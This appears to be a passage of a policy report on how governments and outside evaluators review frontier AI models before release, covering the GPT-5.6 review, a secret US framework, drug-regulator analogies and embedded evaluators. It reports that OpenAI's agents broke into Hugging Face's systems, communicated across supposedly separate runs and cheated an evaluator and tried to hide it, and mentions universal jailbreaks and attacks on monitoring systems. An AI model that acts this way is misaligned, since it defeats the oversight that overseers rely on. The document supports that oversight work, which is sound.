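Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to their safeguards, and it promised staff to work alongside government evaluators. Amazon's report shows that an outside company could influence the outcome, but the customers who lost the model had no part in the decision. Anthropic has since opened a program that lets independent security researchers submit jailbreaks, which adds testers but gives them no say over a release.

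### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had given four private red-teaming organizations access on June 3. On June 24, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

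OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it instead began a limited preview that day with around 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed participants and the government gave feedback. The company said the step was short-term and should not become the "long-term default".

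CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 13 days later than planned.

Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the talks. According to Quartz (2026), federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Fortune (2026) noted that Altman did not specify the changes. They could have ranged from a redesigned safeguard to a shorter list of customers.

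Other testers left a better record. The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and also on METR's review and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Reviewer | Access | Main finding | Documented response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Not described in public accounts of the case | Not described | "Many changes" during talks with the administration |
| AISI | Safety monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live filter results | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks |
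| Four private red-teaming organizations | Safety monitor's reasoning and live filter results, from June 3 | Weaknesses in policy and safeguards | OpenAI addressed all findings before launch |
| METR | Final model, raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version | No reliable measurement, but unlikely to fully automate AI research | None reported |
| Irregular | Sol, run on Irregular's own testing software | Solved 19 of 197 hacking challenges on real software and hardware | None reported |
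| SecureBio | Biological content filters switched off | Beat all earlier models on three of four biology knowledge tests | None reported |
| Apollo Research | Sol and pre-release checkpoints | No evidence of substantially greater risk of scheming than in earlier models | None reported |

OpenAI's responses to AISI and the private red teams show that outside testers changed the product. Delaying the launch 13 days from June 26 probably helped, because it gave the private teams 36 days before release instead of 23. OpenAI has not disclosed which fixes it made in the extra time, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the delay made the model. METR gained nothing from the delay because it had published its review on June 26.

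AISI's result also shows the risk of fixing only the jailbreaks that testers report. OpenAI worked on each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI therefore went ahead with the release despite a known type of weakness, which it planned to manage by monitoring accounts and continuing to test.

In Axios' *Scoop* on the lifting of the restrictions, a White House official said of government approval for the release that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide timing and scope, citing the June order's clause on licensing. The official has a good legal case, because OpenAI agreed to a request. But Lutnick had reportedly asked for approval by the relevant agencies, and Tom's Hardware cites sources who said he warned Altman against a public release without it.

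OpenAI also received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market, and the company probably took that into account. But one of Axios's sources said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive, so fear of similar treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. An oversight body learning from the case should treat the request as a hold in practice, even though no law required OpenAI to obey it.

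The two June cases are hard to reconcile. The government made Anthropic withdraw a model over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, while OpenAI released a model for which AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. The difference may be justified. OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks before the public launch, and it found in its own tests that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Officials may also have known more than Anthropic did about Amazon's finding. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether these reasons explain the difference or the government was inconsistent.

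The companies in the preview took part as customers, and some other businesses had tried the model for months. Their reactions could help OpenAI improve the product, but none of the accounts describes a role for these businesses, civil society groups or the public in the decision about public release.

### The framework finalized in August

The executive order promised a more regular process. A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials showed the final version to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according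 to Fortune (2026), but they could not scan or photograph the document and have since had to rely largely on memory.

The public knows about the framework from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model is a closed one (a model the developer does not publish for download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

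Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This avoids reviewing a model that never ships, but it leaves less time to fix whatever the reviewers find. The framework also explicitly exempts open models after their release. It therefore offers little protection against the strongest Chinese ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose developer doesn't need Washington's goodwill, as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

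By September, companies still had basic questions about how to contact the government, who would review their models and which models counted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework also had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before release. This was a serious omission because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still secret. The latest source to confirm this is *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), from October 13.

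Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The US government has reportedly asked that its agencies test models before AISI does. If an American review used all 30 days and the British one could start only afterwards, the developer would have to postpone its launch or give AISI whatever days remained. But reviews can overlap, as they did when several teams tested GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. Anthropic's decision to leave AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1 came a month after the framework, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

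### The case for private expert review, and against it

There are good reasons to keep parts of a review private. A published cyber benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it, and a detailed report of a working jailbreak would help attackers. Testers of GPT-5.6 could see live results from OpenAI's filters, which OpenAI could hardly have made public. Private review can also be quick. CAISI's extra testing and the talks around it took 11 days, from the start of the preview to the reported go-ahead. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive", though he will need the same officials' goodwill for the next release.

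The first argument against the GPT-5.6 review is that outsiders can check very little of it. The public has to take Altman's word that OpenAI made many changes, and can't judge whether they were the right ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions, but the public mostly has to take the government's part in this review on trust.

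Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases in which a president gives one political party early access to a model, or holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department issued its directive, so even a justified order was bound to look suspicious. The left-leaning center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants disclosure and access to the courts when that happens.

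Critics on the right share much of this diagnosis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order's program a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. Just Security counters that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without a basis in statute. That offers some protection against a formal scheme but little against informal pressure, because a company that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, has no permit denial to challenge in court.

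Large companies gain the most from the present arrangement. They commented on the draft, saw the final text and can afford to keep engineers in Washington. Stan reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A small company with a strong closed model might not know that it should submit the model, or what officials would expect if it did. Open models are excluded, so their developers avoid the review but have no say in rules that may later apply to them.

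Much of this conflict comes from treating everything about a review as secret. The test questions and exploit details should stay private, but the case for hiding the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the responsible officials or the way to appeal is much weaker. After each review, the government could also publish a page with the dates, the version tested, the type of concern and whether the safeguards or the release date changed. This would have taken little work in the GPT-5.6 case, and readers could have judged whether "many changes" referred to anything substantial. Outsiders without security clearance or technical training could then take part by challenging the rules and the record.

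### Amodei's proposed law

Anthropic wants Congress to replace the improvised process. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders with employee-like access to a company), speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The legislation would let the government block risky training, whereas the June order gives it no new power to stop anything.

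David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that leading companies are asking for rules that they can meet and smaller rivals cannot. This concern is serious because audits and resident evaluators cost money, and Anthropic can easily pay for them. How far the charge holds would depend on the details, especially how large a developer must be before the law applies to it. But a public statute would at least let small companies read the rules, which they cannot do under the August framework.

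The plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is separate from the order's 30-day review. Under the waiting rule alone, a company that finished such a model on March 1 could sell it to the public the same week, but its own researchers could not use it to develop a successor until May. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The wait addresses a danger inside the company that a review before public release can miss, but it would not give the reviewers of that release more time.

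## Standing committees that can meet at short notice

The White House framework of August 2026 put no single office in charge of reviews, and in September companies were still asking whom to contact. A standing committee avoids that delay and can start examining the evidence on the first day of a review.

A standing committee can start work at short notice because it makes most of its preparations once and keeps them up to date. Without one, a government reviewing a model due out in a week would have to find people who know biology, cybersecurity and machine learning, and check whether any of them owned shares in the developer or worked for a rival. Lawyers would have to agree on confidentiality terms. The reviewers would then have to decide which tests to run and how to score a model that cheats on them. A standing committee's permanent staff can also start running tests or gathering reports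 before the members meet, though this doesn't make the tests themselves any faster.

### How Europe's drug safety committee works

The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) has been the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) since 2012. Each European Union country nominates a member and an alternate, as do Iceland and Norway. The European Commission adds six independent scientists, a representative of health professionals and a representative of patient organizations. Both representatives are full members, so patients have a say in the committee's recommendations.

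Members may not have financial interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality. They declare their interests every year, and the EMA publishes the declarations. Fees from drug companies cover most of the agency's budget, but European law governs the fees, and a company can't choose its reviewers or stop paying because it dislikes their findings. An AI evaluator that takes no money from a developer but needs the developer's permission to see each model is in some ways less independent than the EMA.

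PRAC normally meets for four days once a month. For each medicine, one member serves as rapporteur, who leads the assessment and drafts a recommendation for the others to challenge. Rapporteurs usually keep the same medicine from one case to the next, so they already know its history when new reports arrive.

The ordinary timetable is slow by the standards of AI. If PRAC needs more data on a safety signal, it typically gives the company 60 days to send a full review of the evidence and allows another 60 days to assess it. Those 120 days are longer than two of the 56-day intervals between OpenAI's flagship models. Monthly meetings also suit short access windows poorly. If meetings start every 28 days, a seven-day window would include the start of one only a quarter of the time.

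PRAC can therefore shorten the timetable for a signal and call extraordinary meetings. European law also provides an urgent procedure for when a country or the Commission is considering a step such as suspending a medicine on safety grounds. PRAC then has 60 days to make a recommendation, or less if its members agree to a shorter deadline proposed by the chair, and a country can suspend the medicine within its borders in the meantime. PRAC only advises, and the Commission makes the binding decision for medicines authorized across the whole EU.

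### The AstraZeneca vaccine, March and April 2021

On March 7, 2021, Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after one recipient died with multiple blood clots and another developed a clot in the lungs. PRAC's monthly meeting began the next day, so the committee was already in session when concern spread. The EMA reviewed the case as a safety signal on an accelerated timetable. The table below tracks the agency's public statements.

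| Date | Events | Position of the EMA or PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | 22 reports of clots among 3 million vaccinated people | No indication that the vaccine caused them, and a fault in the Austrian batch unlikely |
| March 11 | Denmark paused the vaccine; 30 reports among almost 5 million people | Clots no more common than in the general population |
| March 15 | Germany, France, Italy and Spain paused it | Benefits still outweighed risks; extraordinary meeting called for March 18 |
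| March 18 | PRAC held the extraordinary meeting | No overall increase in clots, but a possible link to rare clots with low blood platelets |
| March 29 | Outside experts met at the EMA's request | Review continued |
| March 31 | Germany had just limited the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over | No evidence to support restricting it in any group |
| April 7 | PRAC concluded its review | Rare clots with low platelets listed as a very rare side effect; benefits still outweighed risks |

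PRAC gave governments a usable answer eight days after the EMA's first statement, and a firmer one after 28 days. Its work led Germany, France and Italy to resume vaccination the day after the extraordinary meeting, though Denmark never did.

Much of PRAC's March 18 conclusion held up. The committee had ruled out a faulty batch, which was the first suspicion, and it maintained its view that the benefits outweighed the risks. It also called the link to the rare clots possible but unproven, which was fair given the evidence at the time.

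The statements of March 10 and 11 held up less well. They were based on a comparison of all clots among vaccinated people with the number expected in the general population. Ordinary clots are common enough that a few very unusual ones made no visible difference to the total. By March 18, PRAC had looked at the unusual clots separately. Doctors had reported 12 cases of a clot in the veins that drain the brain among vaccinated people under 50, when PRAC would have expected 1.35.

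The estimated frequency also rose. On March 18 the agency knew of 18 such brain clots among about 20 million vaccinated people, or one in 1.1 million. By April 4 it had 169 reports among about 34 million vaccinated people, or one in 200,000. Part of the increase probably came from doctors recognizing a condition they had just read about. Early counts of a new harm are therefore likely to be too low, and a committee deciding in the first week should allow for this.

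Even the reassurance about clots overall needed qualification. *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S in Denmark and Norway* (Pottegård, Lund and colleagues, 2021) reports on a study that followed about 281,000 vaccinated people. They had 59 clots in veins when 30 were expected, an excess of 11 per 100,000. The study found no increase in arterial events such as heart attacks.

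PRAC could revise its answer without embarrassment because it had said on March 18 that the review would continue. It also had another meeting scheduled for early April, so nobody had to campaign to reopen the question.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks advisory committees of outside experts to vote on questions about particular products, usually in public, and then makes its own decision. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, studied 376 meetings that included votes. The FDA went against the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than the committee.

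*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) looked at 409 meetings on human drugs. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. It granted approval after 97% of votes in favor but withheld approval after only 67% of votes against.

The FDA is mostly stricter than its committees in one study and more lenient in the other. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices and safety measures, and disagreement was more common over safety measures than over new approvals. Neither figure measures how strict the agency is in general.

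A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees doesn't show how much influence the committees have. The FDA chooses which products to send to a committee and writes the questions, and both sides read much of the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the agency ignored the vote. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one side wasn't copying the other. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement more often when committee members were themselves divided, as one would expect if the FDA gives more weight to a clear vote.

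In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee voted on whether the more favorable trial of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, on the ground that it reduced plaques in the brain, which the committee had not voted on. Three members resigned. The committee had no power to stop the approval, but because its vote was public, anyone could see that the agency had overruled its advisers and could ask why. Nobody could check the GPT-5.6 review in this way, because the government published neither its reviewers' findings nor the questions they had to answer.

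### Three ways the design fails

A committee that rarely meets is of little use in an emergency. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. American law normally requires 15 days' public notice of an advisory committee meeting, which is longer than most AI evaluators have had with a model. The rule has exceptions, and the US vaccine committee met twice in ten days during the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause of April 2021. An AI committee would need such an exception in its founding rules, and a quorum small enough to reach by telephone.

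Many committees also see only the evidence they get from the company whose product they are reviewing. On September 21, 2006, an FDA committee discussed Trasylol, a drug that Bayer sold to reduce bleeding in heart surgery, and found its safety acceptable for certain patients. At the meeting, Bayer didn't mention a study it had commissioned of about 67,000 patients, even though preliminary results suggested a higher risk of death and kidney damage. The FDA disclosed the study's existence eight days later, after one of the researchers had alerted the agency, and Bayer suspended sales in November 2007. The committee had expert members and held a public meeting and a proper vote, but it still lacked important evidence. An AI committee could reduce this risk by requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the developer has disclosed every relevant internal test.

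The third weakness is that whoever appoints the members may be able to replace them. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private health insurers have to cover the vaccine. On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He cited conflicts of interest and said the administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to appoint a majority. Two days later he named eight replacements. One withdrew, and the other seven opened the committee's next scheduled meeting on June 25.

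The committee met on schedule even after losing every member, so meeting on schedule is weak evidence that a body is working well. At that meeting the new members voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, although many studies had found no harm from it. In December they voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby, leaving the choice to parents and doctors if the mother tests negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children from 17 to 11, without a committee vote.

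Others stopped relying on the committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, groups of states began writing joint recommendations, and the health insurers' trade association promised to keep covering the earlier list through the end of 2026. The academy and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Boston, suspended the appointments of 13 members and blocked the January changes. He found that the government had probably broken the law, though the ruling was preliminary and open to appeal. It came 280 days after the dismissals, long enough for a developer releasing at OpenAI's recent pace to put out five flagship models.

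No minister could dismiss PRAC this way, because each country nominates its own member. An AI body could get similar protection by splitting appointments among several institutions, staggering terms, and allowing removal only for stated misconduct. Removing a bad member would take longer, but the protection seems worth the delay.

### The EU and UN panels

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission selects the members and supports and pays for their work. The panel can have up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. It can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Because the panel doesn't have to prove the danger first, the alert is well suited to newly released models.

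The panel has no automatic access to unreleased models. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and restrict a model's access to the market. An alert from the panel can therefore lead to a restriction, but the Commission decides whether to take each step. The panel would be stronger if the Commission had to answer every alert within a fixed number of days and publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act.

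The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and less power. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts, who come from all regions, on the Secretary-General's recommendation. The UN provides the staff.

On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer. It found that the agents had communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research, so it was interpreting evidence that others had chosen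 to share. It offered options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but made no recommendations, and it has no authority over any developer.

Still, the brief appeared about two months after OpenAI's July audit, which is fast for an international body. The panel labeled it an advance unedited version so that it could make corrections later. PRAC's provisional statements also allowed for later correction.

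Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the incident mainly as a fault in the models and neglected the company's responsibility. That is partly unfair, since the panel gave overlooked cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release. But it also called the models' goals the graver concern, and a committee that chooses its own first case and frames the question has considerable influence over what others discuss. Tucker and colleagues also criticize the panel as opaque. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. A link to a donor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but published declarations of interest like PRAC's would let readers judge.

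### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-like access on an ongoing basis. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

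The arrangement saves time for the same reasons a committee does. An evaluator who already has a desk, a laptop and a signed contract doesn't have to negotiate access for each model. METR waited five days for OpenAI's answers to its most critical questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whereas an evaluator in the building could have asked the engineers directly. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of it. Testing the model alone can't reveal gaps in those procedures.

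Shorter visits had already shown the value of inside access. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that when the visit began, no one was monitoring OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward). OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

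METR has also tried scheduled reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, using their most capable internal models at the time. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due. A body that reviews on a schedule can catch a dangerous internal model that no release review would have covered.

### How far the developers have kept it

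Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides whether a fact falls into one of them.

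In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was right to disagree publicly with its host, but it did so 113 days after July 15, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in between. A faster body would have published its view on the threshold first and its full reasoning later.

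In its wider assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold it from the public, but a weaker one to withhold it from a government reviewer bound by confidentiality. Such a reviewer could have checked METR's reading of evidence that METR found open to several interpretations.

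Anthropic's other main partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry's success that a nonprofit like METR lacks.

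OpenAI did not name its evaluators until November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It has protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cool-off periods. The work is limited in time and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check models' behavior after training. OpenAI releases a flagship model about every eight weeks, so a six-week assessment could fall entirely between two releases.

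NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and accepts that the pilot may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But he thinks it doesn't meet the stronger pledge of September 12, and that seems right, because OpenAI has so far delivered only a set of visits. A pilot can reasonably start small, and OpenAI could still keep its promise by making the access permanent.

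The table compares the AI bodies on the terms that matter most for an overseer.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Public information and what the Commission obtains for it | No, but the Commission can act on its alerts |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | UN supplies the staff | Company disclosures, METR's investigation and other research | No |
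| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it | METR raises its own funds | Much of what Anthropic's risk teams see | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it | Both companies plan to invest | Employee-like access planned, details unsettled in September | No such power announced |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI invites them | No settled industry system | Areas agreed with OpenAI | No such power announced |

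Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that professional rules would probably disqualify an accountant with such ties from an audit. Money is less of a problem than it was, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though it also accepts free access and computing credits from developers. Staffing is still a problem, because six people can't follow every decision at a company that trains several models at once.

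METR published a finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike and disclosed the redactions, so Gyges goes too far in saying the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. But Anthropic could end the arrangement after a worse finding, much as it left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors check standardized claims by settled methods, but developers don't yet make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. Better contracts can't fix this. For now, embedded evaluators can offer an informed opinion, which makes it more important that others can see the evidence behind it.

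According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could help fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and give an outsider the power to stop, first by contract and later by law. A developer could sign a modest version of this contract now. It would run for two years whatever the evaluators found and include the ten-working-day extension that Apollo could have used for Claude Opus 4.6.

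## Settling the conditions before the release arrives

Even an evaluator with a two-year contract and a desk in the developer's office needs to know what result would count as bad. If debate over this starts when the model arrives, it takes up days meant for testing, and the developer already has a launch date to defend. Pre-authorization moves the debate to before a model is up for review.

The oversight body and the developer first define a class of change. For a frontier model, this might be further training of a model that has already passed a full review, with no new tools and the same group of users. They then choose tests and set a pass mark for each. The updated model might have to refuse at least 98% of a set of dangerous biology requests and score less than 5 points above the reviewed model on a test of hacking ability. They also agree on what sends a release back to full review,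 such as a failed test, a change outside the class or a serious incident with the earlier model. When the release arrives, the body runs the tests on the final version and compares the scores with the pass marks. Some bank rules similarly use a formula to turn a stress test result into part of a bank's capital requirement.

The oversight body should run the tests itself and keep some of the questions secret. If the tests are ready beforehand, it can realistically finish the check in a week. METR got nearly all its results on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in about a week, using tasks it had prepared earlier.

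Using quick checks for even a modest share of releases would shorten the wait for review. In the earlier example of three teams covering five developers, four-week reviews led to an average wait of 180 days. If one release in ten needed only a five-day check, the same formula gives a wait of about 53 days. If half did, the wait would be about 4 days. These figures are rough because the formula is less accurate for a mix of long and short reviews. They also depend on how many releases qualify for the quick check, and a flagship far more capable than its predecessor is the least likely to qualify.

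### A new flu vaccine every year

Influenza viruses change so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine almost every year. Each February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter's vaccine, and national regulators then choose the strains for their own countries. Manufacturers need roughly six months to make and ship the doses. That leaves no time for a large trial of the new version, and little flu circulates in summer to test it against.

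The FDA therefore treats the update as a change to a licensed product. The license already fixes the manufacturing process, the amount of viral protein in each dose, the tests for purity and potency, and the age groups that can have the vaccine. The manufacturer submits a supplement covering the new strain and normally doesn't have to run a new clinical trial. The agency usually approves the supplement within a month or two. The arrangement doesn't cover a new production method, an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response, a higher dose or a new age group. Those changes need new clinical evidence.

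European regulators also used to require a small trial each year, with at least 50 people in each of two age groups and pass marks for their antibody response. They dropped the requirement in the mid-2010s because such small trials, despite their precise pass marks, showed little about how well a vaccine would protect people.

The quick check assumes that a new strain in a familiar process will behave like the old one, and that assumption has failed at least once. In 2010 all three strains in the Australian company CSL's vaccine were new to the southern hemisphere's seasonal program. Young children began having fever-induced seizures soon after their shots, and on April 23 Australia suspended flu vaccination for healthy children under five. Other companies' vaccines against the same strains didn't cause the problem, and CSL's later research pointed to how its process broke up the new viruses.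 So the fault lay in combining an approved process with approved strains, which nobody had tested together in a trial of young children.

### The FDA's plans for devices that change

Medical software resembles AI models more closely, and some of it uses AI. The maker of a patient alarm may want to retrain it on new data several times a year, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. On the most common route, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to respond.

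In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve
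- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and rolling out the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, which has to cover the changes both individually and together, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan include only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. The test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from different sites. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can run the tests, record the results and release an update that follows the plan without further FDA review. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally, and the agency can go to court to seize the product or stop sales.

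One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if the software's ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release an update that meets both conditions. In another scenario, the retrained software performs as well as before on both measures, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer must make a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

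A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tested it. In an example about ventilator software, the company retrains the model as planned but has to test it against a different standard for correct answers than the protocol specified. The company must make a new submission even though the plan covered the change itself. An AI oversight body should copy this rule, because developers often have good reasons to alter a test at the last minute, and any alteration makes the old pass mark hard to interpret.

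The body shouldn't let frontier developers do their own checking, as the FDA lets device makers do, because developers face no comparable inspection. Device makers must run quality systems that the FDA can inspect, and for the riskiest devices the agency must refuse a plan if the maker's system falls short.

Device makers also have a strong reason to agree to a plan, because without one they must file a new submission for each significant change. American AI developers can legally release a model without anyone's permission, so a quick check saves them no time. Pre-authorization will appeal to them only if a law, a contract or a major customer makes full review the default.

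### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

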